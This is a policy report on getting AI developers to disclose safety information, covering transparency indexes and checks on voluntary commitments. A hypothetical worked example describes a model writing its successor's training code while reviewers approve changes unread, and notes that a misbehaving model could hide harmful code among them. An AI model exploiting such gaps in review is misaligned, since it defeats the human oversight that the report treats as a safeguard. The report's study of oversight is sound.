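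| Proposal | Subject | When | Who sees the details | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Capability tests and computing power | Before, during and after training; before and after release | A small government team | No regular report |
| Kolt and colleagues | Development, risks and safeguards | Left open | Governments; participating developers and experts see part | No regular report |
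| Belfield | A planned training run | Before training | The home government or a body it appoints | Whatever is not too risky or commercially sensitive |
| Charnock and colleagues | Internal models | On significant change or every 90 days | Regulators and trusted third parties | A general summary, partly redacted |
| Charnock, Williams and colleagues | Monitoring, security controls and alignment | Continuously | Evaluators inside the company | A detailed report at least quarterly |
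| Kalkar and colleagues | A particular system in a particular use | Before release and during use | The evaluator, the licensing body and the company | A standard statement of scope, result and limits |

### How to publish refusals and redactions

Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for an assessment: nothing, the fact that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They favour a detailed report, which would cover what the evaluators examined, what they found, how sure they are and which of their earlier recommendations the company has yet to act on. The company would then publish a reply, with a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts.

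Before publication, the company would have a narrow right to redact its sensitive information from the report. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't delete a finding just because it was unfavourable. They would also state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. This would place almost no burden on the company, and without it readers couldn't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hid the name of a software tool or the main reason for concern.

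Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write down, before testing, the question they mean to answer and the evidence they need. The final report would separate what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so that a company couldn't improve its verdict by withholding documents. They cite an audit of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about the agency's own algorithm and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely answers.

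Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make a binding decision when the evaluator and company can't agree on access. A body without legal power could use binding arbitration only if the company had signed a contract accepting it. The other terms are probably best settled in the same contract, because a company has less reason to fight over a redaction rule before it knows what the report will contain. METR concluded from its pilot that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

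### Standards that make answers comparable

Even honest answers are hard to compare if each company decides how much detail to give. Three standards deal with parts of this problem.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm into three tiers. The first is public and includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and includes detailed threat models and methods. The third is private and covers training data and specific weaknesses in a model. A developer can share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

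The results can move an item from one tier to another. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level, so a report with few details may be a sign that the model is dangerous. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness than usual when a company claims that its model can't do something dangerous. This makes sense because a false reassurance is the error outsiders most need to catch.

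In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a checklist, developed after consulting 23 experts, for published reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. For example, a company should say what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

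STREAM and the forum's tiers conflict over whether to publish the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities. STREAM calls for a sufficiently detailed account of them, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. The forum reserves even a high-level account for trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts wanted this information public. McCaslin and colleagues offer a way around such conflicts by letting a company leave out a hazardous detail if it gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. This looks practical, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such institutes.

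STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A company could meet every criterion while clearly describing a poor test. The report would still help, because experts could see that the test was poor.

AEF-1 applies to evaluators rather than to companies' own reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes it as a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM. Such a standard is needed because people use the term "outside assessment" for different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum says that an outside assessment may confirm a company's claims, add independence to the method or supply missing expertise. Readers need to know whether a report was written by a biologist who helped the company design a test or an investigator who checked whether its managers told the truth.

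The forum's tiers and the first version of STREAM deal with biological or chemical tests. Neither defines how a company should count the share of its code that humans review, and outsiders know least about internal practices like this. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to tests of cyberattack skills and AI self-improvement. Questions about a company's internal practices would need their own definitions.

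### What could make a company answer

The mildest form of pressure is "comply or explain", under which a company either answers a question or gives its reason for not doing so. Charnock, Williams and colleagues apply this to evaluators' access. Evaluators would get whatever they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. The rule depends on who judges the reasons, because a company could call nearly every question on the list "commercially sensitive". Kalkar and colleagues would also make an objecting company propose an alternative, as the European Union's Digital Services Act allows online platforms to do when researchers request data. This would keep negotiations open if, for example, the company offered a sample of its records instead of the full set.

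A body can also put the same question to every developer, with the same deadline, and publish the results side by side, including the names of companies that didn't answer. Players in the earlier laboratory experiments were too trusting when information was missing, and an explicit "no answer" would at least draw attention to the gap. But a company would be embarrassed only if most of its rivals did answer. Charnock and colleagues also warn that comparisons can backfire, because a company may point to weaker competitors to justify its own practices. In its pilot, METR promised participants that they could withdraw silently. A body that makes this promise can't name companies that withdraw, so it has to choose between the two before it recruits anyone.

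Customers could make answers a condition of purchase. Companies that use AI have their own reasons to want the information. Brundage (2026) argues that weak outside scrutiny makes organisations less confident about using AI where the stakes are high. A buyer has leverage if it is large or can switch to a developer that does answer, but a hospital that needs a particular model this month has very little. Purchasing terms also tend to cover only the product on sale. To learn about an unreleased model, buyers would have to make demands about the developer's general conduct, and most have no obvious reason to care about that.

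Insurers and investors have a more direct interest in the whole company. An insurer could charge more, or exclude certain losses, when a developer won't answer. This would work only if the insurer were the one paying for the harm and knew enough about such harms to price them. Like a developer's own promise to pay, insurance therefore suits ordinary failures better than catastrophes. Investors have influence mainly when a company needs their money, and they may prefer a fast release to a cautious one unless they expect accidents or lawsuits to reduce the company's value. A law can create a similar reward without compelling anyone. In Connecticut's voluntary 2026 pilot, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, a company that passes verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

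Kolt and colleagues rely on reciprocity, so only developers that contribute safety information would receive what the others contribute. This gives companies a reason to join only if the pooled findings are valuable and unavailable elsewhere. Reciprocity is therefore in tension with publication, because a company that can read everything in a public report has no need to join. It may also work least well on the most advanced developer, which has the most to share and perhaps the least to learn. The body would have to set a minimum contribution, or a company could gain access by submitting trivial information.

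Developers may also hold back because they fear being the only one to take part. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit together and each pay a deposit, which they get back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to very rich companies, and an outside party would have to judge their good faith.

The threat of legislation is probably the strongest incentive for developers to share safety information. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, which Kalkar and colleagues attribute to growing public and political pressure. Two months earlier, members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER AI Act, which would require independent assessments of the largest developers every six months. The timing doesn't prove that the bill caused the commitments. For the threat to work, companies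 must believe that legislators will act and that sharing information now will lead to a milder law or none. If they think the law is coming regardless, they may prefer to wait for its terms.

### One question, from request to publication

In a hypothetical case, a developer starts letting an unreleased model write code for training its successor. The developer has promised to report significant changes, so it tells the intermediary. The intermediary then asks what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. This is the fourth of Charnock and colleagues' priority questions.

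Before seeing any data, the evaluators record their definitions and the evidence they need. They will count changes made in the first month, and will treat a change as reviewed only if a qualified person read the code before it took effect. They need the log of changes, a random sample of the code and interviews with the engineers.

The company refuses access to one part of the pipeline, which accounts for a tenth of all changes, because it contains trade secrets. It offers to tell the evaluators how many changes were made in that part but not to show them. The evaluators accept and record that they did not see these changes.

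For the other nine tenths, the company reports that humans reviewed 60% of changes. The evaluators sample 200 of the changes marked as reviewed and find that in 50 of them the reviewer clicked "approve" without opening the code. If that rate is typical, humans actually reviewed about 45% of changes, with a sampling error of roughly four percentage points either way. Interviews suggest this happens because the model writes code faster than the engineers can read it.

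The company then sees the draft and requests three redactions. It wants to remove a description of the changes that skip review, since an intruder or a misbehaving model could hide harmful code among them. The evaluators agree. The company also wants to remove the figure of 45%, because rivals could use it to guess how far the company has automated its research. The evaluators send the exact figure to the government and print "fewer than half" in the report. Finally, the company asks to replace "fewer than half" with "a substantial share". The evaluators refuse, because the company's only objection to "fewer than half" is that it looks bad.

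If humans had reviewed all of the withheld tenth, the share for the whole pipeline would be just over 50%, and if they had reviewed none of it, about 40%. The published sentence therefore reads: "In the model's first month of writing training code, human experts read fewer than half of the changes the evaluators examined; the company withheld a tenth of all changes, which could bring the overall share to about half." A note adds that the redactions don't affect this finding.

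The company could now change its software so that nobody can approve code without opening it, and the evaluators could draw a new sample the next quarter. If the company had refused to answer the question, the report would have said so and given the company's reason. Without the evaluators, the public might have read only that experts review changes to the training pipeline.

### Objections

Companies may stop looking for risks if they have to report what they find. To counter this, Mulani and Whittlestone would give companies specific assurances about how the government could use the information, possibly including protection from liability. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, that would shield companies from liability arising from their reports. Only a legislature can grant that protection. A private body can promise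 to keep a finding confidential, but it can't stop a court from using it. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may be more open in confidential reviews. This is plausible, but confidentiality reduces what the public learns.

Shared information could also leak. Mulani and Whittlestone think a small government unit with strong security would be unlikely to leak, but they give no evidence for this. Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body check evaluators' security, restrict copying and revoke the licences of careless evaluators. These measures address theft and carelessness, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that a court may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a company has shared them. They propose agreeing in advance on how to handle such demands. Letting evaluators read sensitive records on site, without keeping copies, might reduce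 this risk, but it would also leave them with less evidence if the company later disputed their findings.

The last objection is that the companies will capture the body. Companies often choose their evaluators, pay them and decide what they may see. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money. Evaluators would depend less on any single company, but the forum's members are frontier developers, and together they could still withhold money from a body that upset them all. Fixing contributions for several years would help, as would a fund administrator whom the companies can't dismiss.

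Companies can capture evaluators through social ties and shared assumptions as well as money. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and company staff often belong to the same social circles and share the same ideas about which AI risks matter. They fear that the companies will end up setting the questions, with too much attention to catastrophes and too little to everyday harms in workplaces and public services. They propose drawing evaluators from more disciplines and letting lawmakers decide which systems need independent checks. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they might benefit from a broader market, but their point about shared assumptions stands. It also applies to the proposals, since Kolt worked on responsible reporting while at Google DeepMind and two of his co-authors were based there. Insiders know which questions a company can answer,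 but they may be less likely to think of questions it would prefer to avoid.

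## Scores of what developers publish

Several organisations already ask many AI developers the same questions and publish the results. The longest-running is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics at Stanford and other American universities score companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Editions appeared in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The third, still the latest as of December 2026, covers models that their makers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

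### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The researchers score each company on 100 indicators worth one point each. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company earns one point for disclosing how much computation the final training run used, and another for testing for risks before release and publishing the results when the model comes out.

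Two researchers score every indicator independently and settle their differences by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions. Each company then sees its draft scores and can correct them or disclose more information to earn points. Companies clarified or updated an average of 19 answers at this stage, which raised their scores by almost 10 points.

The scoring is fairly lenient. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training run used can still get the point if it admits this and names the cloud provider that does know.

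The researchers have changed how they gather information. In 2023 they searched public sources themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and scored only those that did. In 2025 they asked again, and also wrote reports themselves for six important companies that hadn't submitted any.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
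| Who wrote the reports | Researchers | Companies | 7 by companies, 6 by researchers |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 (the StarCoder project) | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest score | 12 (Amazon) | 33 (Adept) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

### Where the 17 points went

Most of the fall from 58 to 41 happened because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The five companies that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, and the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, which accounts for only about 6 of the 17 points.

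Even those 6 points are hard to interpret, because the questions changed too. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while the researchers adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. The average also combines very different results. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while the average for the other seven fell from 54 to 39. Mistral lost the most, 37 points, but it had written its own report in 2024 and didn't in 2025, and its flagship model was no longer one that anyone could download.

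The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies used to disclose but no longer do. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had published the categories of behaviour it tried to prevent in its Llama 2 model, but for Llama 4 it published neither such a list nor a technical report. Stricter scoring can't explain these cases. But Wan and colleagues picked them as examples of decline, so the cases don't show how large it was overall.

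The average score of the six companies in all three editions rose from 36 to 54, then fell to 43. Companies probably became less open after 2024, though by much less than the headline figure suggests.

### What happened when researchers asked

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a test of whether asking developers for information works, because it kept the previous edition's indicators and scoring standards. The researchers contacted 19 developers and got reports from 14. On average, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which added about 14 points to its score. Writer, for instance, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a short document describing a model and its limits.

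For three companies, the researchers scored the same model in both years, so a new product can't explain the change. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta gained 6 and OpenAI gained 1. Asking for information had the largest effect on AI21 Labs, a small company that had published little, and almost no effect on OpenAI, then the company best known for its frontier models.

A public request from a neutral body can therefore get companies to release information they already have and don't much mind sharing. Some of it was very easy to release. The largest group of new disclosures concerned the people who label and write training data, and in many of these the company said it hadn't used any outside workers. Developers disclosed very little new information about whether they had evaluated their safeguards.

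It is harder to tell how much of this the request caused. Every participating company had volunteered, and the researchers asked them all the same questions. Some had also recently made pledges to the White House, and some told the researchers they took part because customers wanted the information. The companies might have published part of it anyway.

To judge their index's effect, Bommasani and colleagues drew on an earlier project that had a rough comparison group. Researchers had audited face-recognition systems from three companies and found that they worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, the three companies had narrowed these gaps considerably. Two companies left out of the first audit still had gaps about as large as the original three had started with, which suggests that the audit led the three companies to improve.

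The same comparison shows no such effect for the transparency index. The six developers that joined in 2024 averaged 57.5, only a point less than the eight scored before, so being scored in 2023 seems to have made little difference. The request in 2024 could explain why both groups did well, but so could a general trend in the industry. With so few companies, it might be easier to randomise the questions than the companies. Researchers could ask each company about a random half of the indicators and search public sources for the rest, then compare how much new information appeared in each half.

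When the researchers asked again in 2025, 30% of the companies they contacted submitted reports, down from 74%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). All seven of these companies had also taken part in 2024. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a firm selling to businesses.

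The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for the six whose reports the researchers wrote. Open companies are more willing to take part, which explains part of this gap. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. The gap was much wider for data and computing power, where outsiders can find little without the company's help.

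The 2025 edition did produce one gain that matters for safety, in what companies disclose about protecting their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An earlier check on the White House pledges had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect them. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index itself.

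The five Frontier Model Forum members scored in 2025 all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little reason to earn a high one. That would make sense if much of their audience doesn't treat silence as a bad sign.

### What stayed hidden in every edition

Three subjects have remained largely closed since 2023:

- Training data. In 2024 only the StarCoder project earned points for disclosing the copyright status and licences of its data, or what personal information was in it. In 2025 eight of the 13 companies earned nothing on the indicators for the size, make-up and availability of their data.
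- The use and effects of models. Companies earned 11% of the available points on this subject in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, when no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.
- Evidence that safeguards work. In 2025 only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards performed, and no company released what outsiders would need to repeat such a test.

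Companies earned 17% of the available points for disclosing information about computing power in 2023 and 51% in 2024, but only 26% on the revised questions in 2025. That year, the companies thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it, and only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run had used.

Some companies explain why they refuse to disclose information. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators, while Google gave more specific reasons, such as the risk that rivals could combine its computing figures with other details to work out its methods. Specific reasons are more useful than a stock sentence because they give an intermediary a concern to address. In Google's case, an intermediary could offer to keep the figures confidential or ask for a rough range.

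Wan and colleagues think differences this large mostly reflect how much each company values transparency, since IBM earned all 34 points on data, computing power and other resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. This explanation may be unfair to the frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, and it advertises trustworthiness to business customers. It had more to gain and less to lose by disclosing than a company in a close race to build the most capable model.

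### The OECD's questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also asks companies to report on their practices but doesn't score them. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, is a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations follow the 11 actions in a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

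Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven are Japanese. The first round produced 25 reports. Microsoft had pledged to answer the OECD but declined to take part in the transparency index a few months later, and Anthropic left the index's researchers to write its report. Companies may find a questionnaire without grades easier to accept than a scored index.

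It also produces less comparable answers. One aim of the OECD's reporting system was to let outsiders compare how organisations manage risk, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. But organisations could adapt their answers to their own circumstances, and Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research project at a Mexican university, notes that most wrote in general terms and gave few figures. Organisations also vouch for the accuracy of their own answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires them to attest that the information is true to the best of their knowledge, and CADE adds that the OECD does not certify the companies it lists.

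The OECD (2026) launched a second version of its questionnaire in May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, and those that filed by 1 September will feature in the OECD's next review. The new version is also open to organisations that use AI but don't develop it, so additional reports may add little about frontier models.

### Grades for safety practice

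The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks, grades how safely companies behave as well as how much they disclose. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent companies a survey to fill gaps, for example on whistleblower protections. The scorecard has a row for survey responses, but the description of the method doesn't give the total number of responses.

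A panel of seven experts graded each company in each area, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. This method leaves much more to judgement than the transparency index does, but it lets an expert give a serious test more weight than a minor document. The institute published only the average grades, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel gave the top three their best marks for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans to keep control of very powerful AI.

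Grades for information sharing have mostly fallen since Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Of the eight companies in both editions, only Google DeepMind and Meta improved. Anthropic dropped from A− to B+, and xAI from C to D. Small changes like Anthropic's may be due more to how the experts graded than to what the company did.

### Do the scores reward volume?

A common worry about transparency scores is that companies can score well by publishing a lot of material that has little to do with safety. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should first work out who needs information and what decisions it would inform. Both authors have ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure. Their example is an Anthropic report on misuse of its models, which described, among other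 cases, a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and security teams can use such cases to look for similar threats. The transparency index gives one point for disclosing misuse incidents, the same as for disclosing how much water a training run used.

Ten of the 2025 indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the safeguards its developer built into it. If scores mostly reflected how much developers publish, a ranking on those ten alone should differ considerably from the full ranking. The table also gives the Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026, where they exist.

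| Company | All 100 indicators | The 10 on risks and safeguards | Overall safety grade | Information-sharing grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 3 | C | B− |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | C | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | D+ | D+ |
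| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | D− | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | F | D− |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | F | D |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | – | – |

The objection is partly right. OpenAI rises from seventh place to tie for second with Anthropic, while Writer drops from second to sixth. Google, which published its Gemini 2.5 model card late, earned only three of the ten points. But IBM stays first, and the companies at the bottom disclose little about anything. A very low total is therefore a reasonable sign that a company shares little about safety, but a middling total is a poor guide to how open it is on the subject.

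The safety grades broadly follow the transparency scores, with DeepSeek as the main exception. This is weaker evidence of a link between transparency and safety than it seems, because the institute's experts also rely heavily on public evidence. A company with good but unpublished practices would score badly on both.

Bommasani and colleagues accept much of the criticism, acknowledging that companies can game a transparency score and that some disclose only what is easiest. In 2024, 12 of 14 developers described their models' risks, but only four had evaluated the risk of intentional harm. For the next edition, Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. To get credit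 for a test that outsiders can repeat, it also has to release the code and prompts.

These changes make it harder to score points with empty answers, but disclosing water use still counts as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. Wan and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because they did not set out to rank companies by safety. They want transparency to serve several public goals, including competition and protection from a range of harms. Someone worried about severe risks could use their published data to give the relevant indicators more weight.

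Reweighting can't fix a gap in coverage, though. The researchers score one released flagship model per company, so a developer could earn all 100 points without revealing anything about a more capable model it uses only internally.

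## Checks on whether developers kept their promises

Transparency scores measure companies against a standard that academics chose. Since 2023, AI developers have also made public promises, mostly to governments, and outsiders can try to check whether they kept them. The main promises are the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

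### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page text contains eight commitments, which the companies said they would follow until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody cancelled the commitments, so they outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI.

Jennifer Wang and three co-authors broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using wording from the original text. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the group settled disagreements. They counted only what each company had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Each company therefore controlled its own score, but the scorers had to rely on its own account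 of what it did.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

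| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The overall average overstates how well the companies kept their promises. Half of them don't make models that produce audio or images, so they earned full marks for watermarking without doing anything. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average falls to about 47%.

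The average for weight security includes a score of zero for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. But a table in the longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* shows Palantir meeting all three indicators, which would raise the average to 23%. Weight security ranks last either way. Among the frontier developers, only Anthropic described a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

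### Who could show that they shared information

All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine got credit for giving other companies unpublished information. Seven belonged to a forum that passes on information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with a government.

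Few companies could show that they had shared any information, though they could easily show that they had joined something. Even the two points for sharing with a government are generous. OpenAI and Anthropic earned them by signing agreements that let the US institute test their models, but the agreements don't show what the institute learned. The scorers were stricter with Meta, which claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. They counted that as public reporting, a separate commitment.

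An earlier check used a different method but reached a similar result. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and her co-authors' summary, Heikkilä found evidence of technical measures such as watermarking, but less progress on sharing information.

### What a zero can mean

A company scored zero on an indicator if the scorers found no adequate published evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have kept its promise without telling the public. The scorers may also have missed a document, since companies often take pages down or bury them in their websites.

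Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company has some reason not to describe how it secures its weights, because the description could help an attacker. A company that shared test results with a government may not have been free to say so. The scores therefore don't show that 14 of the 16 companies told governments nothing.

Some companies may also have received zeros because the promises barely applied to them. The first seven signatories' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and protecting model weights matters little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

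A point also isn't proof of good conduct, because the scorers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other behaviour undermined it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Zeros for public reporting are much easier to interpret, because the companies had promised to publish. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for publishing safety evaluations. OpenAI ranked first but earned nothing for reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses. The commitments let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, but that exception could hardly justify publishing no safety evaluations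 at all. Unless the scorers overlooked something, most signatories broke this promise.

Wang and her co-authors suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did to fulfill each part. A company could do this without revealing sensitive details, and outsiders could then tell whether it had done nothing or had just not reported what it did. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions, though someone else would still have to verify the claims.

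Such reports could also help show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. If so, the first group's higher scores may be due more to which companies signed early than to the effect of signing.

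### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

The 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Their promise to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" has no deadline and requires no record of what a company shared, so only the recipients can tell whether a company kept this promise.

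Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted twelve companies that had. All twelve were signatories, so eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. IBM was among the eight, although it ranked first in that month's transparency index. A company can evidently be open about its data and computing power without publishing a framework for severe risks.

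*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the same month, graded the twelve companies' written frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so every company could have raised its score considerably by copying promises that competitors had already made. Most frameworks didn't quantify how much risk the company would accept or specify which capabilities would make it pause development.

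Anthropic and G42 did far better than most companies on the grades for information sharing. Those grades measure how firm a company's promise is, so a company could earn a high grade without sharing anything. The White House scores, by contrast, are based on evidence that a company acted.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In early April, a Google product manager told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published one on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics complained that it was short and left out important details about tests for severe risks. A fuller technical report followed in June.

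On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to say which government bodies and outside testers had examined each model, and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But *Time* magazine reported that Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it.

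Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had run its own tests before release. Signatories had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and they set no deadline for publishing results. But calling the release experimental is a weak excuse, because the public could already use the model and was exposed to any risks it carried.

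The parliamentarians wrote too late to have sped up the publication of either document. Journalists' questions in April may have had some effect, though Google had already promised to publish. Public criticism could draw attention to the gap, but nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had broken a commitment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it published a new version without this unilateral commitment.

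Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. The company also gave other reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done less about AI risk than it had hoped, and one company acting alone might be unable to put in place the strongest security measures in the old framework.

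The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and to having outsiders review some of the reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that METR has since reviewed several of them.

Kaplan has a point that a company that pauses alone while rivals carry on loses its lead and may not make anyone much safer. But Anthropic had strong rivals in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing hurts the company. Anthropic dropped the promise as its models were becoming more capable, and so more likely to trigger a pause.

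The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could still comply by raising its thresholds, since each company sets its own.

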